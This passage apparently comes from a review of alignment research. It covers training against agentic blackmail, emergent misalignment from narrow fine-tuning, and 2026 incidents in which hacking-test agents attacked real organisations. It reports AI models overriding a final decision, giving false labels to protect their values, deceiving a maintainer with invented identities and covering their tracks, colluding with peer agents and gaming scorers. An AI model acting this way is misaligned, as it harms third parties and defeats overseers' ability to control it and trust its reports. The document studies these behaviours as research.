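If a model falls back on old habits where safety training has gaps, a developer can also try to improve those habits. Kutasov and colleagues used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on text that another model wrote to resemble ordinary documents. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about its constitution, as well as stories about AI characters who behave well. Training on a large mixture of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is much higher than the 22% in the table because it covers only blackmail and comes from a model with little safety training.

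Many of the stories described how an AI character set boundaries or stayed calm under criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. Although the stories were not about blackmail, adding about 12,000 of them reduced harmful behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the other documents alone. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI systems would have worked.

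Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so the training did more than teach models to recite it. But models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a model can know the character its developer describes without fully adopting it.

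Anthropic also changed its reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which had consisted mostly of chats containing a harmful request. The researchers added descriptions of tools that the model never needed and varied the system prompts more, but left the users' requests unchanged. The model then improved somewhat faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. The absence of tools may have been a constant in Claude's training, like the coin's position in CoinRun, though changing it had only a small effect. The experiment can't show how much the tool descriptions helped, because the system prompts changed too.

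### The same cheese preferences for two reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested more directly whether stated reasons affect what a model learns from examples. Model spec midtraining trains a model on documents that discuss its spec, including the reasons for the behaviour the developer wants. This extra stage comes after the model's first training on text and before its fine-tuning on demonstrations.

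Their simplest experiment was about cheese.

1. They wrote two specs with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things.
2. They trained one copy of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents about each spec.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing the cheese preferences.
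4. They asked both about subjects other than cheese.

The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, just as the CoinRun training levels had been consistent with two goals.

Unsurprisingly, a model trained on documents praising affordability favours affordable things. However, models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly. Learning to prefer cream cheese apparently strengthened whichever value the documents had given as the reason for that preference.

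Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, using two open Qwen models. Their spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The later demonstrations were short conversations without tools, although the test involved long tasks that required them.

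| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Chat training can therefore carry over to agents if the model has first learned what the examples are meant to teach. But the advantage of training on the documents first shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. After training on up to 80,000 demonstrations with written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero even without the documents. For that model, the documents mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed, and the test had become too easy to show whether they did anything more.

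### Checks by other researchers

Anthropic developed these training methods, wrote most of the tests and ran them. Kutasov was an adviser on Li and colleagues' project, so it is not an independent check. However, Li and colleagues used open models and published their code, which lets others repeat the work. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of harms and that they worked mostly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

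No outside group appears to have repeated the advice experiment. OpenAI has tested training on documents, with less encouraging results. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, it imitated its full training process on a model about the size of o4-mini. Documents about aligned AI improved behaviour in situations close to those in the documents, but made no measurable difference in tests of agents. In chat tests, documents about aligned and misaligned AI produced similar improvements, which would be odd if their moral content caused the improvement. OpenAI concluded that further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

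Kutasov and colleagues had found that the benefit of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning. The results may differ because Kutasov's team used reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI imitated the wider mixture it uses for products, and because the document sets were different. Developers should therefore check for the benefit at the end of training, since a good result halfway through may not last.

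Zhang and colleagues provide the best outside evidence about the finished models. They wrote 35 new scenarios set in seven industries, including finance and healthcare. In each, an agent doing ordinary office tasks learns from emails or documents that it faces a threat, such as replacement or loss of access to data, and that it has a harmful way to respond. They removed the time pressure of the earlier tests and ran each scenario 25 times per model, for a total of 875 runs each.

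Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%, or roughly 61 runs against two. This supports Anthropic's claim that its later training generalises better, since Anthropic did not write the situations tested. It doesn't identify the cause, because Anthropic changed many things between the two models. OpenAI's rate also fell, from 12.5% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5. The problem persists in the industry, though, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of runs.

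The original scenarios have become less useful for measuring progress. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of them, on blackmail and corporate espionage, with four newer models, and none of the 48 runs seems to have produced a harmful action. The paper calls for harder, less widely known scenarios. Developers may have trained models on the published scenarios, and the models' training data may include descriptions of them.

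Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures, and their results qualify the 0.2% figure. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent at an AI company. The team plans an experiment that the agent believes will remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. The agent has objected, but the project lead has said the decision is final. Sonnet 4.6 interfered with the experiment without permission in 11 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them.

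These figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave at work, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures. They also adjusted the scenario while testing particular models, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. Even so, they found a situation in which a model that scored almost perfectly on 35 scenarios overrode the people in charge more than half the time.

### Rules or judgement

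Sonnet 4.6 interfered with that experiment, apparently for an ethical reason. Whether that counts as a failure depends partly on how much freedom a developer wants a model to have. How much freedom to allow is also the main issue in the debate over whether to train models on rules or on judgement.

Rules are predictable and easy to check. If a spec forbids an agent to change an experiment without approval, an auditor can look for unauthorised changes without assessing the agent's motives. But the people who write rules can't list every situation, for the reasons McCarthy gave. A model that understands why a rule exists may be able to act well in situations the rule doesn't cover, but it may also talk itself out of rules that do apply. Lynch and colleagues quote a passage from Claude's constitution warning that a model "may convince itself that some unusual action is justified". The constitution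 tells Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining over taking drastic action on its own.

Anthropic's first constitutions were lists of short principles. A model criticised and revised its own answers using a principle drawn at random, then chose the better of two answers in the same way. In 2023, Anthropic researchers tested whether one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace the list. The largest models generalised from it and expressed no interest in power or self-preservation, but longer lists still gave finer control over specific harms. These results came from conversations, and Claude 4's behaviour later showed that they might imply little about agents.

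According to Li and colleagues, Claude's present constitution relies more on explanation and judgement, while OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules. This contrast is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Model Spec deliberately mixes several kinds of guidance because a list of rules would not be enough. A constitution that favours judgement can also be tested to some extent. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197.

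Li and colleagues compared three specs built around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced agentic misalignment, but the one with reasons was better at preventing *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

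This is a good argument for giving reasons, at least when the worry is that a model will twist a rule. It is a weaker argument against rules, since more detailed rules also helped and all three specs contained the original five. Five rules and two mid-sized models are also a narrow basis for designing a whole constitution.

### What written principles leave open

Rules are predictable only if readers agree on what they mean. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a deadly outbreak and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. The same rule against harm supported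 its later decision to let them out, because keeping them there might do more harm than good.

He and colleagues then adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and asked five open models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models did not all give the same answer in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules this happened in more than 85%. One of the two required that a response "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

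That sounds worse than it may be, because a single dissenter out of five counts as disagreement. Suppose each model departs from the usual answer 13% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the five are not unanimous is

$$1-0.87^5-0.13^5\approx 0.50.$$

So five judges who are each fairly consistent could still disagree in half of the cases. Rewording the rules probably increased the disagreement, because it turned principles for choosing the better of two responses into tests of whether a single response complied. If a user wants help with a spreadsheet, it is unclear whether an answer that never mentions equality breaks the equality rule or the rule doesn't apply.

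Some of the ambiguity can be removed. Telling all the judges to read a rule the same way, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose, generally made them more consistent, though the best instruction varied by rule. Rewriting unclear rules also helped. But judges can agree on a bad reading, and someone still has to choose between a rule's wording and its purpose when they conflict.

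Lynch and colleagues found a case where the wording of a rule and the model's values both affected the answer. They gave Claude models transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction, for instance to help with mass surveillance, and asked them to label whether the AI had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt said that transcripts with that label would be used to train future models not to refuse such instructions. Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label "compliant" in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said instead that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used for this training, the rate of false labels fell to 16.7%. For Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

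The models seem to have given false answers to protect behaviour they considered right. A stricter definition that counted any refusal as non-compliance, whatever its motive, reduced Mythos Preview's false labels from 85.6% to 6.7%. The model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of attempts, mostly because it declined the task, which the constitution allows. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time. The researchers had chosen transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to defend, so other subjects might produce far fewer false labels. But when people use a model's answer as a measurement, a narrow rule and a way to decline look much safer than trusting the model's judgment about what its answer should achieve.

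Careful wording is also limited because training on one principle can change how a model treats others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained open models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Claude's constitution, and measured the effect on a set of 66. How similar two values sounded in writing was almost useless for predicting these effects (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the model's internal activity while it applied the two values worked better (0.45), but left much of the variation unexplained. Reading two principles side by side therefore gives an author little idea whether teaching a model the first will strengthen or weaken the second.

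## Fine-tuning on one subject that changed behaviour on others

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others far more than a developer might expect. If a company fine-tunes a model on a few thousand programming examples, the model's advice about money or marriage can change along with its code.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

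Betley's team fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security flaw. Afterwards the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity. Betley's team named the effect *emergent misalignment*, and Nature published the work in 2026.

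*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control conditions from the original study. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not start giving harmful answers, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the training examples presented as educational. The educational condition is more informative because a student who asks for a flawed program gets what they asked for. The effect apparently depended on both the flaws in the code and what the request implied about why the assistant wrote them.

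Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder to find in a dataset.

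The loss of safety training can't fully explain why fine-tuning on one subject causes misalignment on others. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. They also used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. That model also became misaligned on other subjects, even though a reward is only a number and contains much less information than a written answer.

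The rate of harmful answers varies widely between experiments. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of only 4.5% for a larger model trained on bad medical advice. Domingues and colleagues warn that such rates also depend on the choice of questions and on the model that grades the answers. But when they trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the effect was close to zero, so a poor choice of questions doesn't explain the effect.

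Further training can suppress the effect. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, though the model remained more likely to write insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution about such quick recoveries, because one in its own experiments depended largely on the length of the training answers. Some repairs may also only hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which repaired models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when the prompt contained certain cues.

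### Health training that improved other behaviour

If training a model on bad medical advice can worsen its behaviour on other subjects, training it on good medical advice might improve that behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They trained two copies of a model with the same amount of computation. One received OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement-learning tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mixture with conversations about health and rewarded what they call beneficial behaviour.

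The researchers defined this behaviour through 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and *corrigibility* (accepting correction or shutdown). In their wider dataset, a health conversation might require the model to correct an unsupported medical claim or help someone stop a medication safely. A grader scores each answer against criteria written for the relevant trait.

The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests that were not about health, and its average improvement across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. The table shows four of the results. Higher scores mean better behaviour.

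| Test | Standard training | With 5% health examples | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 | Yes |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 | Yes |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 | No |

Scores improved significantly on 14 tests, got significantly worse on one and did not change significantly on four. The abstract lists general misalignment among the improvements, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 27% of the time even if the health examples had no effect. Because this measure is the one most closely related to emergent misalignment, the health study is weaker evidence for the reverse of Betley's result than its abstract suggests. The gain on impossible coding tasks is much harder to dismiss, although a score of 40 means the model still often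 cheats.

The health examples covered a narrow subject but rewarded broader values. A model that has learned to admit uncertainty about a diagnosis has learned much of what it needs to admit that a coding task is impossible. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their tests may depend on some of the same tendencies as the training, and consider this part of their hypothesis. The advice conversations that improved Claude's conduct as an agent also combined unfamiliar subjects with values the test required.

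Several further checks used a different model, trained on beneficial behaviour in 12 subjects, so they are only indirect evidence about the health-only result. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly. Discussing difficult situations was therefore not enough to produce the gains, which came from what the training rewarded. The 12-subject model also refused more often on the alignment tests, 23.9% of the time compared with 13.2% for standard training. Refusals explain some but not most of its gains. Among answers where neither model refused, it did better on 19 of 20 tests, but its advantage in avoiding deceptive reasoning disappeared.

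Finally, the researchers tried to undo the good training by fine-tuning the 12-subject model on bad medical advice. Its general misalignment score fell by 8 points, compared with 36 for a model that had not gone through any reinforcement learning. Good values, once learned, may resist later harmful training, but the protection may instead have come from the standard reinforcement learning, which the comparison model had also missed.

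OpenAI ran the study on its own models, using both public and internal tests, and nobody outside the company can repeat the training exactly. Some of the tests use real user conversations, which is reassuring. The 12-subject model improved on 14 of these 16 tests, though by only 3.6 points on average.

### Holding out whole categories of harm

*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that is easier to repeat. The researchers first trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to be helpful, without any safety training. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 responses to harmful requests.

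A larger model had written the safe responses by criticising and revising harmful ones under one of four constitutions. One constitution was based on the consequences of actions, another on duties that hold regardless of consequences, and a third on virtues such as honesty and justice. The fourth described an assistant that exists to serve humans and defers to their authority.

For each constitution, the researchers trained one broad model on many kinds of harmful request and two narrow models, one only on requests related to harassment and the other only on requests related to illegal acts. Some requests belong to two categories, such as a request to threaten a neighbour with a home-made gun, so the researchers removed examples involving weapons from the harassment set and examples involving misinformation from the illegal acts set. They could then test each narrow model on a kind of harm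 missing from its safety examples.

All the narrow models were significantly safer than the helpful-only model on a general safety benchmark and on the category held out from their training. Del Pinal and colleagues call this *emergent alignment*. However, a model that had only learned to refuse anything that sounds harmful would pass the same tests, and a model with no safety training has a lot of room to improve.

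So the researchers also asked whether the models endorsed various ethical statements. A model trained on harassment examples revised under the consequentialist constitution agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with beliefs about absolute duties. A habit of refusing wouldn't produce that pattern. The result suggests that the model learned some of the moral outlook behind the examples, although endorsing a statement is much easier than acting on it.

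The constitutions also ranked in a different order after broad training than after narrow training. A developer who picks the constitution that scores best on familiar kinds of harm may therefore pick one that generalises less well to other kinds.

### A shift in character

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters, or *personas*, from its first training on text, and that fine-tuning changes which of them it tends to imitate. Flawed code is more typical of a malicious programmer than of a helpful one, so training on it strengthens the malicious persona, which also affects the model's answers to questions about humanity or how to get rich.

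A simplified calculation shows how this would work. Suppose a model can answer as a helpful persona $h$ or a malicious persona $m$. After $n$ examples of flawed code, the odds of the malicious one are

$$\frac{P(m\mid \text{data})}{P(h\mid \text{data})}=\frac{P(m)}{P(h)}\left(\frac{P(\text{flawed code}\mid m)}{P(\text{flawed code}\mid h)}\right)^{n}.$$

If the odds of the malicious persona start at 1 to 1,000, and it writes flawed code 40% of the time while the helpful one does so 2% of the time, each example multiplies the odds by 20, and three examples raise them to 8 to 1. If the user instead asks for flawed code for a class, both personas will almost always write it, so the ratio in brackets is about 1 and the examples barely change the odds. This matches the educational control. Like the CoinRun levels that fitted two goals, the insecure code fits both a narrow habit and a broad malicious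 character, and only the context makes the broad character less likely.

Real training adjusts a network gradually and does not follow this formula, so researchers have looked for personas inside the models. Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, some of which people can interpret. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened those whose activity had increased most. The most influential feature, which they named "toxic persona", is normally active when the model processes speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers showed no misalignment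 at that level.

The researchers selected features for their effect on misalignment, so it isn't surprising that the selected features affected it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) partly addresses this problem by extracting persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then comparing interventions on them with interventions on random directions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

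### Overlapping patterns

The rival explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model patterns from particular examples, and that these patterns affect other questions to the extent that the model already represents those questions as similar to the examples. The model doesn't need to have a character for this to happen. If this explanation is right, the effect should fade as questions become less like the training data, and different datasets should change the model in different ways. A general change of character should appear more evenly, wherever the new character would act differently.

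Li and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested these predictions on 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They recorded the original model's internal activity on each question and measured its distance from the average activity on the training prompts. After harmful fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to that average. The correlation with distance averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such pattern.

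Format also mattered. Rewriting medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average, even though the content was unchanged. The internal changes also differed between datasets. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction associated with misalignment lowered the rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that all harmful training activates a single evil persona.

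The most direct comparison was with models that had simply been told to be evil. The instruction made answers more harmful overall, but distance from the insecure-code data had little consistent effect across the four models tested. The average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. The instructed models varied widely, with a correlation of −0.66 for one and +0.69 for another.

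The −0.73 correlation is also less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the correlation from the internal layer where it was strongest. In three of the four datasets, the closer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful.

The control conditions count against a theory based on similarity alone. Secure and insecure code can answer the same requests, so both datasets can be equally close to a test question, yet only training on the insecure code makes the answers harmful. Similarity helps explain where an effect appears, but the persona account better explains why there is an effect at all, because it considers what the examples imply. The persona account also fits the health study, whose largest reported gain was in coding, which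 is far from a medical conversation in both subject and format. Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on examples, so their account may not apply to reinforcement learning in the same way.

The two explanations can be combined. Fine-tuning may strengthen several character-like features, which then have most influence on questions resembling the training data. Wang and colleagues found ten influential features, many of them related to sarcasm, and different datasets activated different combinations. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to keep personas apart. Some results are hard to explain by malice. For example, training on unpopular but harmless tastes, such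 as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues conclude that the cause has not been settled.

### Predicting where a value will spread

A developer could avoid some of these surprises by predicting them before training. Liu and colleagues made the most systematic attempt at this, using a four-step method, in their October 2026 study of values from Claude's constitution.

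1. They trained separate copies of four open models, each on a single value, using either pairs of better and worse responses or demonstrations.
2. They tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and measured how training on one value changed support for the others.
3. In the original models, they recorded internal activity on responses that followed a value and on responses that opposed it. The average difference gave each value a direction inside the model.
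4. They checked whether training on one value had more effect on values with similar directions.

If a model follows a value in a share $a$ of scenarios before training and $a'$ afterwards, the transfer score is

$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model gives honest feedback in 60% of scenarios. If training it to respect users' choices raises that rate to 80%, the score is 0.5, because the training has closed half of the gap to 100%. If the training instead lowers the rate to 30%, the score is −0.5.

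The correlation of 0.45 between internal similarity and transfer corresponds to only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, since $0.45^2\approx 0.20$. Training on honesty may affect caution more than the reverse, but a symmetric measure of similarity gives the pair the same score in both directions. This limits any symmetric measure to a correlation of about 0.89. Most of the error therefore has a source other than this symmetry, and a better method might remove part of it.

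Liu and colleagues trained a model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted messages into its conversations that went against those values. Models whose values had similar internal directions were more likely to stick to them, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no significant relationship with how likely models were to stick to them. Even a rough prediction based on internal directions can help in choosing which values to train together.

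Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test questions before harmful fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Small changes to a question can make such predictions unreliable. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, average harmfulness scores on the same question varied by 50 points or more out of 100, and distance from the training data did not reliably predict the changes. A more detailed measure predicted them better, but they had to fit it to the model's answers after harmful training, so it could not have predicted the changes before that training.

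Training a model to have a desirable trait can also have harmful side effects. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them flatter users more and make substantially more errors. A developer who wants a kinder model therefore has to test its accuracy too, and internal similarity can help decide what else to test first. It can't yet do this for values concerning extreme risks, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. Liu and colleagues left those values out because models would not write the opposing responses that the method requires.

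## AI agents that acted on real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations, or tried to deceive real people, during tests of their hacking ability. Nobody had told the agents to do this. An agent in such a test is told to break into something, so to behave well it has to recognise which targets it has permission to attack and leave the others alone.

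Developers run these tests to find out what a model can do, so they switch off some of the safeguards that protect their public products. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way.

### Six runs at Anthropic

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a secret hidden on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the environment. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look.

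Claude therefore had to work out for itself that some of its targets were real, and the three models responded differently to the evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four of these runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

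Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in the run it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. The date was correct, but it presumably looked wrong because the model had learned from text written in earlier years. This distribution shift affects every model in use.

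The third model, an internal research version of Claude, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models that recognised a real system and kept going had assumed the system was part of the challenge. But it reports such reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs, so the assumption is less well supported for the other two. Human security testers often attack real companies with the companies' permission. In the two runs with reported reasoning, Opus 4.7 may therefore have recognised that the company was real but mistakenly believed it was allowed to attack it, though it had no evidence of permission.

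In a later assessment, Anthropic took a more serious view of Mythos 5's behavior. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, but there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

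Like moving the coin in CoinRun, this edit separates two explanations that fit the original run equally well. Either the model misjudged its surroundings, or it would have attacked anyway. The result favours the second explanation, but it comes from one transcript, and a model that sees a greater chance of harm may still think the harm unlikely.

### Nineteen actions in the British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

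Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the number of runs with such actions better shows how common the behaviour was.

That agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a real maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

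The agents had no explicit instruction against using the internet in this way or deceiving people. AISI explains that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed one. Claude 4 had already given reason to think they might, because its safety training in chat had not reliably carried over to agents. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. This explains only part of the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

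There is some evidence that the model made an honest mistake. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches it found while searching. Its attempt to cover its tracks shows that it expected someone to object, but this is much weaker evidence that it believed its target was real, since an agent in a simulated attack would also hide from simulated defenders.

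AISI calls the evidence mixed on how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Its technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog, leaves the question open, and the published evidence does not clearly favour either interpretation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The evidence is much clearer for OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a specific flaw in a program to obtain a flag. Most of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

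Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the instructions for the task, which did not involve Hugging Face, clearly limited each agent to the intended flaw and specified that it would fail if it used another approach.

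About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving their tasks, but they believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them, and they attacked mainly to look for clues about the scorer. This proxy misled the agents even though they were wrong about what it measured. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have had full marks by just submitting the flags.

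Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought the group's research into cheating would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then added "Yet goal solution."

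A few agents refused. One described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." The refusals show that an agent could draw the right conclusion from what it saw. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part. Tens of thousands of agents ran in these experiments and most never joined the board, so we can't infer from the 90% figure what a typical agent would have done if it had found the messages.

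In one transcript, an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, writing "GO authorization arrived!" It had recognised the limit but accepted permission from an agent that had no authority to give it. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings. If the requests they received from other agents in that training were always legitimate, they had no occasion to learn to distinguish a message from another agent from an order by someone in charge. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

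Two conditions seem to have made the behaviour more likely. The first is that the test gave many agents a task they could not complete honestly. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The second is that the agents had practised getting round limits during training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside a task had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced them.

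In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the tendency to compromise its infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but it also means that a low rate measured in ChatGPT would have been a poor guide to the same model's behavior in the laboratory.

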